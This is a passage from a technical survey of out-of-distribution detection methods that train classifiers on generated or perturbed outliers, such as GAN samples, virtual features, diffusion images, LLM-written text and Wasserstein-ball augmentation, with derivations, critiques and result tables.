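The proof covers the space of possible weights with a fine grid, shows that the sample averages are accurate at every grid point, and uses the slope limits to extend this to the weights in between. A corollary applies the result to every generator that appears during training, provided each supplies fresh samples and the number of rounds is not extremely large.

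The result compares the lowest loss on a sample with the lowest loss on the full distributions. It does not show that alternating updates reach either, so it is weaker than Song and colleagues' conclusion that training can achieve the optimum of Theorem 2. SEE-OoD also does not meet the result's requirement that the loss terms be bounded, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. WOOD's bound has the same problem. The reversed term for generated samples is easier to handle. The score is bounded and has a limited slope, so the same proof works with that term as printed in the objective.

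The required sample size is a greater obstacle. The small discriminator in the simulation has 771 weights, and with three classes the outlier term varies over a range of 2/3. For an accuracy of $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives a required sample of about 34,000 outliers before including the constant and the logarithm, whereas the simulation had two. Generated outliers cannot make up the difference, because the theorem's sample size includes only independent draws from the distribution of real outliers.

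## Generating outliers without examples of them

SEE-OoD needs at least a few real outliers to guide its generator. If there are none, a method has to generate outliers from the familiar data alone, and its design determines where they fall. Outliers too close to the data make the classifier less confident on familiar inputs, while those too far away are easy to recognise and do little to train it on the space in between.

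### A GAN aimed at the edge of the data

In *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) first trained a classifier on two Gaussian classes in two dimensions and taught it to be unsure about 100 outliers. When the outliers were scattered over a square 100 units wide, the classifier stayed overconfident around the data. When they were scattered over a square 40 units wide, about six times as densely, it was confident only on the data. They concluded that outliers near the data are the most useful.

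Their classifier loss is cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times the mean of $\kappa(x)$ over the outliers, where $\kappa(x)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the uniform vector to the classifier's output. It is zero when all classes are equally likely and grows with confidence. Outlier exposure, introduced a year later, uses the same loss up to a constant, but with real outliers. Here a GAN supplies them, with the objective

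$$\min_G\max_D\ \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\kappa(G(z))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{in}}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log(1-D(G(z)))\big].$$

$D$ is the GAN's discriminator, separate from the classifier. The first term pushes the generated samples towards inputs that the classifier is unsure about, and the last two pull them towards the data. Lee and colleagues expected these effects to balance at the low-density boundary of the data.

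The ideal solution is less tidy. The following derivation from the published objective does not appear in the paper. Let $p$ be the density of the data and $g$ that of the generated samples. Suppose that $D$ is optimal and that the classifier gives the uniform vector somewhere outside the data. Wherever there are data, the best generator then has

$$g(x)=\frac{p(x)}{e^{\beta\kappa(x)}-1},$$

as long as this adds up to at most 1. The rest of its probability can go anywhere outside the data where the classifier's output is uniform. With $\beta=1$ and ten classes, $g$ is about 2% of $p$ where the classifier is 99% confident and more than twice $p$ where it is 50% confident. So if the classifier is 99% confident on all familiar images, about 98% of the generated samples may lie at any distance from them. The cause is the weakness of the Jensen-Shannon divergence described earlier: it has the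 same value for all pairs of distributions that do not overlap. In practice a smooth, half-trained $D$ may still keep the samples close.

In joint training, the algorithm updates $D$, the generator and the classifier in turn. The generator and the classifier both lower $\kappa$ on the generated samples, so they cooperate, as in the version of SEE-OoD with the discriminator's sign reversed. An unfamiliar input that the classifier labels with 99% confidence has a high $\kappa$, so the generator is trained to avoid producing such inputs, even though they are the mistakes that most need correcting. Lee and colleagues also state that the algorithm must converge because every step lowers the objective, but this argument fails because the update of $D$ raises the objective.

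They tested a 13-layer VGG network with the maximum-softmax baseline as detector. The table gives the percentage of OOD images rejected when the detector accepts 95% of CIFAR-10:

| Training of the CIFAR-10 classifier | SVHN (house numbers) | TinyImageNet | LSUN (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 13.7 | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| SVHN as observed outliers | 99.8 | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| GAN outliers | 25.4 | 35.0 | 39.1 |
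| GAN outliers with a diversity penalty | 13.2 | 44.8 | 49.1 |

Training on real house numbers from SVHN made the detector nearly perfect at rejecting them but slightly worse on the other datasets. The GAN's outliers improved detection on all three datasets, though the detector still missed most of the OOD images. The diversity penalty, which discourages the generator from producing similar images, helped on two datasets and hurt on the third. With SVHN as the familiar data, where the task is easier, the GAN raised the share of LSUN images rejected from 46.3% to 98.9%.

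Lee and colleagues trained the generator without real outliers but used real outliers for tuning. For each OOD dataset, they chose $\beta$, the batch size and the learning rate using 1,000 images from that dataset, and they reported the best test result for each method.

*Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) tried the same kind of GAN on a toy problem. Even after much tuning, its samples lay close to the data but did not cover the whole boundary, so the classifier is not trained to be unsure in the gaps.

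### An evidential network with a Wasserstein GAN

*Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* keeps this joint training but changes both the GAN and the measure of uncertainty. Like the street-scene network of Brosch and colleagues, its classifier, WENN, outputs an amount of evidence $e_k\ge0$ for each class. The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over probability vectors) with parameters $\alpha_k=e_k+1$. The OOD score is the vacuity, or lack of evidence:

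$$u(x)=\frac{K}{\sum_k\alpha_k}.$$

With three classes, the parameters $(50,50,50)$ describe an input with strong but conflicting evidence, and $(1,1,1)$ describe one with no evidence. The expected class probabilities are uniform in both cases, so WOOD's Wasserstein score would be 2/3 for both, but the vacuity is 0.02 for the first and 1 for the second. A threshold on vacuity can therefore accept a familiar image on the border between two classes and still reject an unfamiliar one.

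The classifier minimises the expected squared error of its class probabilities on familiar images, minus $\beta$ times the mean vacuity of generated images. The generator and critic solve

$$\min_G\max_f\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{in}}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_z[f(G(z))]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[u(G(z))\big],$$

where $f$ is a Wasserstein critic with a gradient penalty. With the Wasserstein distance in the objective, moving away from the data now has a price.

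The published setting, $\beta=0.1$, penalises distance from the data very heavily. A generator that copied the data exactly would have a distance of zero, and vacuity never exceeds 1, so with an ideal critic the best generator's Wasserstein distance from the data is at most $\beta$, or 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one colour value of one pixel by 26 of its 255 steps moves an image farther than that. At its optimum, the generator would produce near-copies of familiar images, and the classifier would learn to find no evidence in them.

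The useful outliers must therefore come from earlier in training. The first samples are far from the data and later ones move closer, so the classifier trains on samples at a range of distances. Training stops when the estimated distance levels off, partly so that the classifier does not lose its ability to recognise the distant samples. The location of the outliers thus depends on how training proceeds and when it stops.

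With a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, WENN's vacuity had a reported AUROC of 99.5% on CIFAR-100 and 100.0% on SVHN. On CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax reached 86.3%, outlier exposure 86.0%, and the GAN of Lee and colleagues 84.0%, though the GAN result came from a VGG network. The same evidential network trained without generated outliers reached 75.0%. The researchers chose WENN's settings partly by how well it detected OOD inputs, which may have inflated its lead. They also did not test the evidential network with an ordinary GAN in this comparison, so it is unknown how much the Wasserstein distance contributed.

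### VOS and the tails of the feature distribution

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) considered images too hard to generate well, so *VOS* generates outliers as internal features instead. It takes the features $h(x)$ from the second-to-last layer and fits a Gaussian to each class, with separate means and a shared covariance matrix. For each class, it then draws 10,000 points from the Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as a virtual outlier. It repeats this throughout training, as the features change.

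The score depends on the energy, $E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is high when all the logits are low. Energy retains something that softmax discards. The logits $(10,10,10)$ and $(0,0,0)$ give the same probabilities, but their energies are −11.1 and −1.1. A small network $\phi$ converts the energy into a score $S=\sigma(\phi(E))$ between 0 and 1, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the loss is

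$$\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\text{virtual}}\big[-\log S(v)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{in}}\big[-\log(1-S(x))\big]\Big).$$

Virtual outliers are less extreme than "one in 10,000" suggests, because distances from the centre vary relatively little in many dimensions. For a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, the average distance from the centre is about 1.3, and the farthest of 10,000 points lies about 4.3 away. In 128 dimensions, the average is 11.3 and the farthest point lies at about 14.0, only a quarter farther out. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If their features followed the fitted Gaussian, the farthest would lie at about 13.9, so a virtual outlier would be barely farther out than the most distant training image. VOS also does not check whether an outlier drawn for one class lands inside another.

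The shape of the rejection region is another difficulty. The logits are linear in the features, so if $\phi$ increases with the energy, VOS rejects a convex region of feature space in which every logit is low. No convex region can contain outliers on all sides of a class without also containing the class. A more complicated $\phi$ could reject very low energies too, but its output would still depend only on the energy. With 128 features and ten classes, at least 118 independent directions leave every logit unchanged, and an outlier displaced along one of them has the same energy as the point it started from. The network can get around this by changing how it maps familiar images to features, but the synthetic outliers contribute little to that change because they enter the network above the layers that compute the features.

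VOS was the first of these methods to work well in object detection, where the network has to find and label several objects in one picture. Du and colleagues trained a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone on the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC and tested it on other objects from the MS-COCO photographs. VOS had an FPR95 of 47.5%, compared with 56.9% for plain energy and 60.9% for the GAN of Lee and colleagues, and accuracy on the known objects did not fall. On CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets, VOS had an FPR95 of 24.9% with a WideResNet-40 and 22.5% with a DenseNet, compared with 33.0% and 27.4% for plain energy. The GAN's results varied much more between the two networks, from 37.3% with the WideResNet to 83.7% with the DenseNet, where even the maximum softmax did better, at 48.7%.

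An ablation on the object detector suggests that the exact placement of the outliers accounts for only part of the gain. Replacing them with Gaussian noise in feature space lowered the AUROC from 88.7% to 86.0%, still above the GAN's 83.7%. Adding noise to familiar features instead lowered it to 68.0%.

### ARES and the search for more distant outliers

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, argue that outliers made at the edge of the familiar data resemble that data too much. Their plots show some of VOS's virtual outliers inside the classes, which fits the calculation above. ARES tries to move farther out in four stages:

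1. "Escape" blends each training image with pictures of fractals and keeps its label.
2. "Expansion" mixes the features of two blended images, $\tilde h=\lambda h_i+(1-\lambda)h_j$, with $\lambda$ drawn from a Beta(2, 2) distribution.
3. "Estimation" fits a single Gaussian to all the mixed features, ignoring class, and takes outliers from its least likely region.
4. "Divergence" trains the network to separate the energies of the blended images from those of the outliers.

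Despite its name, the expansion stage cannot produce points outside the region its inputs already span, because a mixture of two points lies on the line between them. For independent pairs and this choice of $\lambda$, mixing shrinks the covariance matrix to 60% of its original size. Mixing fills the gaps between classes, and any points farther out must come from the fractals or the tails of the fitted Gaussian.

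In a one-dimensional example with two narrow classes at −10 and 10, the mixed features lie between the classes, and the Gaussian fitted to them has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of about 7.7. ARES sets its likelihood threshold at the 128th lowest value among 10,000 mixed features. If it draws new points from the corresponding tails of the Gaussian, they lie beyond about ±19, well outside both classes. No outlier appears midway between the classes, because the Gaussian's likelihood is highest there. The published description could also mean that ARES picks its outliers from among the mixed features, the least likely of which are at ±10, on the classes themselves.

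The training loss is $\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+0.1/J$, where $J$ stands for the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of energies. To calculate it, Jung and colleagues treat the average of two Gaussians as a Gaussian, although it is not one. The resulting $J$ can grow without limit, whereas the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, so the loss keeps pushing the two sets apart after they have separated. $J$ is symmetric, so it does not determine which set should have the higher energies. The printed decision rule accepts inputs with high energy, the reverse of the usual convention.

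With a WideResNet-40, ARES had an average FPR95 across five OOD datasets of 8.6% on CIFAR-10 and 38.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 32.3% and 71.6% for VOS. ARES was trained for 500 passes through the data, and most of the other methods for 100. With 100 passes, its FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 13.5%, so longer training explains little of its lead over VOS.

The fractals explain more of the gain over VOS, which uses no outside images. Fractals are outside images, even if they show no particular object. When Jung and colleagues removed the escape stage, the FPR95 on LSUN rose from 6.0% to 11.3%, which is worse than the 8.4% they report for VOS. Removing expansion or estimation raised it to only 7.1% and 6.8%, respectively. These smaller differences may be noise, because the full method's own result varies between 4.8% and 6.1% across their tables. They do not report the natural control, a classifier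 trained on the fractal blends without any virtual outliers.

### Steering a diffusion model towards the unfamiliar

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also follow a written prompt. Earlier outlier generators, such as Dream-OOD, perturbed the internal code that represents the prompt. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *GOOD* that a small change to this code can alter the image a lot or hardly at all. GOOD steers the image itself, without changing the prompt.

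At step $t$, the diffusion model uses the noisy image $x_t$ to predict the finished picture $\hat x_0$. GOOD computes an OOD score $A(\hat x_0)$ with an ordinary trained classifier and shifts the next image in the direction that raises the score:

$$x_{t-1}=\text{denoise}(x_t)+\frac{\rho_t}{\sqrt{a_t}}\,\nabla_{x_t}A(\hat x_0)+\sqrt{\bar a_{t-1}}\;\mu_t\,\nabla_{\hat x_0}A(\hat x_0).$$

The constants $a_t$ and $\bar a_{t-1}$ come from the noise schedule, and $\rho_t$ and $\mu_t$ set the strength of the guidance. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs retraining at this stage.

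GOOD uses two versions of $A$. One is the energy, which rises as the classifier's logits fall. The other is the distance from the picture's features to the $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training features, which is large in sparse parts of feature space. Energy guidance tends to make the whole scene abstract, with surreal colours and materials. Neighbour guidance keeps the picture realistic but adds rare details, such as odd fur patterns or a bird in an unusual posture.

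The prompt and the strength of the guidance determine where the outliers fall. Each prompt contains "a high-quality image of" followed by a familiar class, so the picture starts near the data, and stronger guidance moves it farther away. Gao and colleagues used 25 settings for energy guidance and seven for neighbour guidance instead of looking for one best strength. They generated 23,000 images that range from almost ordinary to very strange. A guided image takes 5.7 times as long to make as an unguided one, but earlier methods typically needed over 100,000 images.

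They then fine-tuned a ResNet-34 on these images with a loss like that of VOS. Because the outliers are pictures, they pass through the whole network and can change its features. The results with ImageNet-100 (100 classes of photographs) as the familiar data are averages over four OOD datasets, in percent:

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, unchanged classifier | 48.7 | 89.5 |
| GAN of Lee and colleagues | 85.4 | 67.0 |
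| VOS | 49.0 | 90.0 |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8 | 92.0 |
| NCIS, another diffusion method | 33.9 | 93.3 |
| GOOD, energy score | 30.8 | 92.8 |
| GOOD, combined score | 17.7 | 96.3 |

The virtual outliers of VOS, so helpful on CIFAR-10, made almost no difference here. GOOD's own outliers lowered the FPR95 of the energy score from 48.7% to 30.8%, a clear gain, though the AUROC is slightly below that of NCIS. The rest of the improvement comes from a different score at test time, which mixes energy with the nearest-neighbour distance $d$:

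$$S(x)=w\,d(x)+(1-w)\,E(x),\qquad w=1-e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\Vert q_{\text{in}})}.$$

The energy is first rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $c$ is a positive constant. The weight $w$ depends on how much the neighbour distances of the *whole test set*, $q_{\text{test}}$, differ from those of familiar images, $q_{\text{in}}$. The detector can therefore favour neighbour distance on textures, where it works best, and energy on the other datasets. Even without synthetic outliers, choosing the better of the two scores for each dataset would lower the average FPR95 of the unchanged classifier from 48.7% to 35.0%.

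A deployed detector would rarely receive batches made up entirely of outliers. If 1% of the incoming images are outliers, the divergence is at most a hundredth of its value for such a batch. A weight of 0.86 on neighbour distance would then fall to 0.02 or less, so the detector would rely almost entirely on the energy score. The 30.8% is therefore the fairer figure for judging GOOD as a way of generating outliers.

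On CIFAR-100, a diffusion model that generates 128-by-128-pixel images gave an average FPR95 of 19.5%, compared with 25.7% for a 512-pixel model and 34.5% for FodFoM, the best earlier method in the comparison. On pictures of places, the 128-pixel model did much worse than FodFoM, with an FPR95 of 54.9% compared with 42.3%.

GOOD has two weaknesses that these averages do not capture. Like the generator of Lee and colleagues, it is guided by the classifier's own score, which leads it away from unfamiliar images that the classifier accepts with confidence. Many of its "outliers" also still show the class named in the prompt. An abstract picture of a hen, for example, is in-distribution by the definition that Zhang and colleagues use. Training on such pictures may cause false alarms on drawings or unusual photographs of familiar things. The small drop in accuracy on ordinary photographs, from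 87.6% to 87.2%, does not measure these false alarms.

### Outliers that keep the background

In *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) aim to change the object in an image while keeping much of the scene. They found that detectors trained on earlier synthetic outliers did much worse on near-OOD images. A detector that relies on the background can distinguish a bird from a gazelle, but not a gazelle from a leopard if both stand in grass.

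Their method, SONA, starts from a real training image. It adds noise for a randomly chosen number of steps and then removes the noise under new guidance. Let $\psi(c)$ be the difference that a prompt $c$ makes to the noise the diffusion model predicts. Where this difference is large, the image region matters to the prompt. Where it is small, the region is background. With masks $M_S$ for the regions that matter and $M_N$ for the background, the guidance is

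$$-M_S(c_{\text{in}})\,\psi(c_{\text{in}})+M_N(c_{\text{in}})\,\psi(c_{\text{in}})+M_S(c_{\text{out}})\big(1-M_N(c_{\text{in}})\big)\psi(c_{\text{out}}).$$

For a photograph of a barn and the new label "airliner", the first term removes the barn, the second preserves the background and the third adds features of an airliner outside that background. The source image and the two labels therefore determine where the outlier falls, and no classifier is involved.

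The classifier's loss combines cross-entropy, a term that pushes its output on the outliers towards the uniform vector, and a term that reduces the mutual information between the features of each outlier and those of its source image. The printed formula for the uniform term lacks a logarithm. As it stands, it adds up the softmax probabilities, which always sum to one, so it would have no effect on training. The test score is the energy. With a ResNet-18 and 200 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, the AUROC figures, in percent, are:

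| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Energy | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| Outlier exposure, real images | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| VOS | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Dream-OOD | 80.6 | 92.3 |
| SONA | 88.4 | 95.9 |

VOS again barely changed the plain energy score. SONA needed control over where in the image its guidance was applied. Applying the guidance to the whole image gave 82.9% on near-OOD images, about the same as using no outliers. Removing the old object and adding the new one in the right regions gave 84.6%, and also preserving the background gave 88.4%.

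The new labels came from the other 800 ImageNet classes, which gave SONA a ready list of things its classifier had not learned. Prompts taken from a large web collection still gave 87.3%, so this list mattered less than one might expect. A greater risk is that a few steps of noise can leave the original object in place, and SONA includes no check that it has gone. The classifier could also learn to recognise traces of the diffusion model instead of unfamiliar objects, but that alone could not produce these gains because the test images are real photographs.

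Yoon and colleagues stress that SONA needs no additional dataset. This is true of the training procedure, but Stable Diffusion learned from a huge number of captioned web images, including many of things the classifier does not know. GOOD depends on the same source, so both methods still use outlier images indirectly, through a model trained on them.

### Stand-in outliers for text

Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, generate text outliers with a large language model, Llama 3 70B. For near-OOD text, they give the model in-distribution examples and ask for text from the same domain but a different class. For far-OOD text, they have the model write a few seed examples, then include these in a second prompt to make the output more varied. They filter out texts that are invalid, repetitive or the wrong length. The wording of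 the prompts determines where the outliers fall relative to the in-distribution data.

The detector is a smaller model, Llama-2 13B, fine-tuned to choose between three labels: the two familiar classes and "OOD". It therefore rejects inputs by assigning them to an extra class rather than by low confidence. This design did badly in image tests. When Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN as an eleventh class, it rejected 99.6% of the SVHN images but none of the TinyImageNet images. In VOS, treating the virtual outliers as an extra class raised the FPR95 from 47.5% to 65.3%.

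The familiar data were online comments labelled for toxicity and a set of chatbot answers labelled for unethical behaviour. The figures are FPR95, in percent:

| Familiar text | OOD text | Energy, no outliers | Written outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | school mathematics | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Comments | programming exercises | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Comments | film reviews | 70.4 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
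| Comments | ToxiGen (toxic statements) | 84.9 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Chatbot answers | school mathematics | 47.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Chatbot answers | programming exercises | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chatbot answers | other harms, first group | 92.5 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| Chatbot answers | other harms, second group | 92.9 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

For mathematics and code, the written outliers worked as well as real ones. They did much worse than real ones when the OOD text closely resembled the familiar text. In the first group of other harms, accuracy on the familiar task also dropped from 83.5% to 68.9% with written outliers and to 73.5% with real ones.

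The detector's accuracy on the same familiar data differs from row to row, which indicates that Abbas and colleagues trained a separate detector for each kind of OOD text. The comparison with the energy detector is therefore uneven, because that detector was given no information about the kind of outlier it would be tested on. A language model can evidently replace a collection of real outliers when someone knows what kind to expect. The experiment does not test kinds of outliers that nobody anticipated.

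### The dispute over real and invented outliers

Song and colleagues defend using observed outliers by arguing that outliers made only from familiar features misrepresent real ones when the two overlap in those features. Du and colleagues reply that real outliers are often impossible to obtain, and that a large outside collection must be carefully cleaned to remove familiar classes.

The objection is convincing for VOS and ARES. If the network gives dogs and cats the same features, no point in feature space can represent "dog but not cat", and a virtual outlier placed at their shared features would only make the network less confident about cats. Training on a real picture of a dog can give the network a new feature that separates them, but so can training on a generated picture, so the objection is much weaker against SONA. The results for text are consistent with the objection, since real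 examples had their largest advantage on chatbot answers very similar to the familiar ones.

The evidence also supports the worry that a detector trained on observed outliers learns to reject only the kinds it has seen. Lee and colleagues' classifier rejected only house numbers. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided this with a huge, varied set of photographs, so the problem seems to be a narrow sample rather than the use of real images. When Du and colleagues trained their object detector with real outliers from the large OpenImages collection, it reached an AUROC of 90.2%, compared with 88.7% for VOS. Someone who can gather such a collection has little reason to prefer virtual outliers. SEE-OoD is meant for someone with only a dozen pictures of one defect.

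Without observed outliers, there is also nothing to tune the settings on, a problem that advocates of this approach seldom discuss. Lee and colleagues chose their settings using images from each OOD dataset, and WENN's settings also depended on its detection results. Gao and colleagues justify the weight of GOOD's outlier loss with an AUROC of 96.28%, the same figure as in their final ablation. A user with no outliers would have to guess these values, and the published results do not show how well the methods work with guessed values.

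## Training against the worst outliers in a Wasserstein ball

Observed outliers include only some of the unfamiliar inputs that a detector will meet. A second way to go beyond them, without a generator, is to consider every distribution within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the observed outliers (a Wasserstein ball) and train the classifier on the one it handles worst. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for a set of possible distributions instead of one.

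Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call their version DAL. Let $A$ be the distribution of the observed outliers, $O$ that of the outliers met in use, and $\ell(x)$ the outlier exposure loss, which is zero when the classifier gives all classes equal probability. If $\ell$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{O}[\ell]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{A}[\ell]+L\,W(O,A).$$

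This follows from the dual form of the Wasserstein distance, because $\ell/L$ respects the slope limit. Here the distance compares sets of inputs or features, whereas WOOD's score compares class probabilities. The bound suggests training on more than $A$ itself, so DAL solves

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\alpha\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,A)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell],$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights and $\rho$ is the radius of the ball. No algorithm can search through all distributions $Q$, but the supremum has a dual form that treats the $m$ observed outliers one at a time:

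$$\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sup_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\gamma\lVert x'-x_i\rVert\big]\Big\}.$$

Each outlier moves to the point that maximizes the increase in loss minus a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit of distance moved.

### Three outliers and a fixed budget

Suppose a two-class classifier has one internal feature $h$, equal to the difference between its two logits. Its outlier loss is $\ell(h)=\log\cosh(h/2)$, which is zero at $h=0$ and grows with confidence. Three outliers lie at $h=0$, 1 and 3, and the Wasserstein ball has radius 1. The radius limits the average distance the outliers move, so together they can move at most 3 units.

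| Use of the budget | Positions | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 1, 3 | 0.33 |
| one unit each | 1, 2, 4 | 0.63 |
| all on the first outlier | 3, 1, 3 | 0.61 |
| all on the second outlier | 0, 4, 3 | 0.73 |
| all on the third outlier | 0, 1, 6 | 0.81 |

The best of these choices puts all the allowed movement into the outlier that already had the most confident prediction, and raises that confidence from 95.3% to 99.8%. The Wasserstein ball does not ensure that a moved outlier is still an outlier. If familiar images of one class lie near $h=6$, the moved outlier lands among them, and training then pushes the classifier to be both certain and uncertain in the same place.

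A distribution can also split a point's mass between locations. Moving a tenth of the third outlier's mass 30 units away and leaving everything else in place gives a mean loss of 0.824. Moving smaller shares farther brings the mean loss ever closer to 0.825, which is the original mean loss plus the radius times ½, the steepest slope of $\ell$.

The same thing happens in larger networks. The following result is an original derivation from DAL's objective and does not appear in the paper. DAL moves the features of the second-to-last layer and measures distance by adding up the absolute changes. The logits are linear in these features, so $\ell$ is convex in them. Let $V_{kj}$ be the final-layer weight from feature $j$ to class $k$, and $\bar V_j$ the average of that feature's weights over all classes. If the features can take any value, then

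$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,A)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_A[\ell]+\rho\,\max_{j,k}\big|V_{kj}-\bar V_j\big|.$$

So the ideal form of DAL is ordinary outlier exposure plus a penalty on the largest weights of the final layer. The penalty doesn't depend on where the outliers lie, so it doesn't search for new ones. It may still help as a kind of smoothing, because smaller weights make confidence grow more slowly across feature space.

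The radius also has no fixed meaning. A network could multiply all its features by ten and divide the final-layer weights by ten, which would cut the penalty to a tenth without changing any prediction.

### How DAL finds its worst case

In practice, DAL starts from a trained classifier and fine-tunes it for 50 passes through the data. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw 128 familiar images and 256 observed outliers, and compute the outliers' features.
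2. Add a tiny random perturbation to each outlier's features.
3. Improve each perturbation with ten steps of gradient ascent on the loss minus $\gamma$ times the distance moved.
4. Lower $\gamma$ if the average distance is below $\rho$ and raise it if the average is above $\rho$, keeping $\gamma$ between 0 and a maximum of 10.
5. Update the whole network on the familiar images and the perturbed features.

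The printed algorithm has two mistakes. It adds the perturbation to the image instead of the features, and its formula for limiting $\gamma$ always returns zero, which would remove the penalty on transport. The paper's text describes both steps correctly.

Because the loss is convex, an exact search in step 3 would move no outliers if the penalty per unit of distance were above the loss's steepest slope, and would move some without limit if the penalty were lower. The search takes only ten steps, which keeps every move finite, so the number and size of the steps help determine which outliers the classifier trains on.

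### What the guarantee assumes

Let $R(w)$ be the classification loss plus $\alpha$ times the mean outlier loss on $O$, and let $R(w;\rho)$ be the same quantity with the worst distribution in the ball in place of $O$. For the trained weights $\hat w$, the theorem states that with high probability

$$R(\hat w)\ \le\ \min_w R(w;\rho)+\alpha L\max\{W(O,A)-\rho,\,0\}+\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ shrinks as the samples of familiar images and outliers grow. The theorem assumes bounded losses, a loss with slope at most $L$, and training that finds the exact solution of the min-max problem. Ten steps of gradient ascent can miss the worst case, so the last assumption is a strong one. And because DAL searches among features, the guarantee concerns distances between features, which change as the network trains.

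Wang, Fang and colleagues point out that a larger radius shrinks the middle term but raises $R(w;\rho)$. For a fixed classifier, these two effects can cancel exactly. If the classifier's steepest slope is $L$, the formula for the supremum gives a worst loss in the ball of $\mathbb{E}_A[\ell]+\rho L$. If $\rho$ is smaller than $W(O,A)$, adding the remaining $L(W(O,A)-\rho)$ gives $\mathbb{E}_A[\ell]+L\,W(O,A)$, which is the bound for ordinary outlier exposure. Training against the ball therefore improves the guarantee only if it produces a classifier with a smaller slope or a better fit.

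### DAL's results and the effect of the radius

The main experiments used a WideResNet-40, the maximum softmax as the score, and 80 Million Tiny Images as the source of outliers. Wang, Fang and colleagues tuned the settings on held-out familiar images and held-out outliers from that source, so the tuning didn't use the test outliers. The figures are FPR95 in percent, averaged over five OOD datasets:

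| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, 10 passes | 4.7 | 43.1 |
| Outlier exposure, 50 passes | 3.1 | 37.4 |
| DAL without the gradient search | 3.3 | 36.5 |
| DAL | 2.7 | 29.7 |

The main comparison is between 10 passes of outlier exposure and 50 passes of DAL. Longer training alone accounts for about 80% of the gain on CIFAR-10 and 43% of the gain on CIFAR-100. The search clearly helps on CIFAR-100, but unevenly. Compared with 10 passes of outlier exposure, the FPR95 fell from 46.7% to 19.4% on house numbers but only from 16.3% to 16.1% on LSUN scenes. DAL also helped with outliers close to the familiar data, lowering the FPR95 from 29.4% to 25.5% with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as OOD.

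On ImageNet, DAL's advantage over outlier exposure is about one point, rather than the six points implied by the published averages. The published average for outlier exposure is 52.6%, but its results on the four datasets average 47.9%, compared with 46.6% for DAL. The 52.6% is outlier exposure's result on one of the four datasets, apparently copied into the wrong column.

A sweep over the radius, with the other settings as in the main experiments, gave these FPR95 values:

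| Radius $\rho$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.0 | 33.6 | 30.4 | 33.8 | 96.6 |

At a radius of 100, the detector does no better than guessing, which would give 95%. At smaller radii, the choice of radius matters little. The differences on CIFAR-100 are hard to trust because the main experiment, which used a radius of 10, gave 29.7%, four points better than the sweep at the same settings. Five runs with different random seeds varied by less than one point.

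### W-DOE perturbs the weights instead

Wang, Han and colleagues, in *W-DOE*, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in 2025, leave the outliers where they are and perturb the network's weights. For a layer with weight matrix $V$ and input $z$, and any square matrix $B$,

$$\big[V(I+\lambda B)\big]z=V\big[(I+\lambda B)z\big].$$

Changing the weights in this way has the same effect as changing the layer's input. A network that trains on an outlier with perturbed weights is therefore in effect training on a different outlier. The published proof relies on an approximation for several layers together.

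W-DOE also changes the definition of "worst". DAL looks for a high loss, but some outliers may have a high loss under every classifier, and training on them achieves little. W-DOE looks for high regret, which is the loss minus the lowest loss that any setting of the weights could reach on the same distribution. Computing this exactly would mean training a new network for every distribution, so the algorithm estimates it by how quickly the loss changes when all the logits grow in proportion. Working out the published formula gives

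$$\kappa(x)=\Big(\sum_k\big(p_k-\tfrac1K\big)z_k\Big)^2,$$

where $z_k$ are the logits. This depends only on the classifier's output. An outlier that the network could easily learn and one that it could never learn get the same estimate if their logits are the same. In the two-class example, $\kappa$ is 1.8 at $h=3$ and 8.9 at $h=6$, so it favours confident predictions even more strongly than the loss does.

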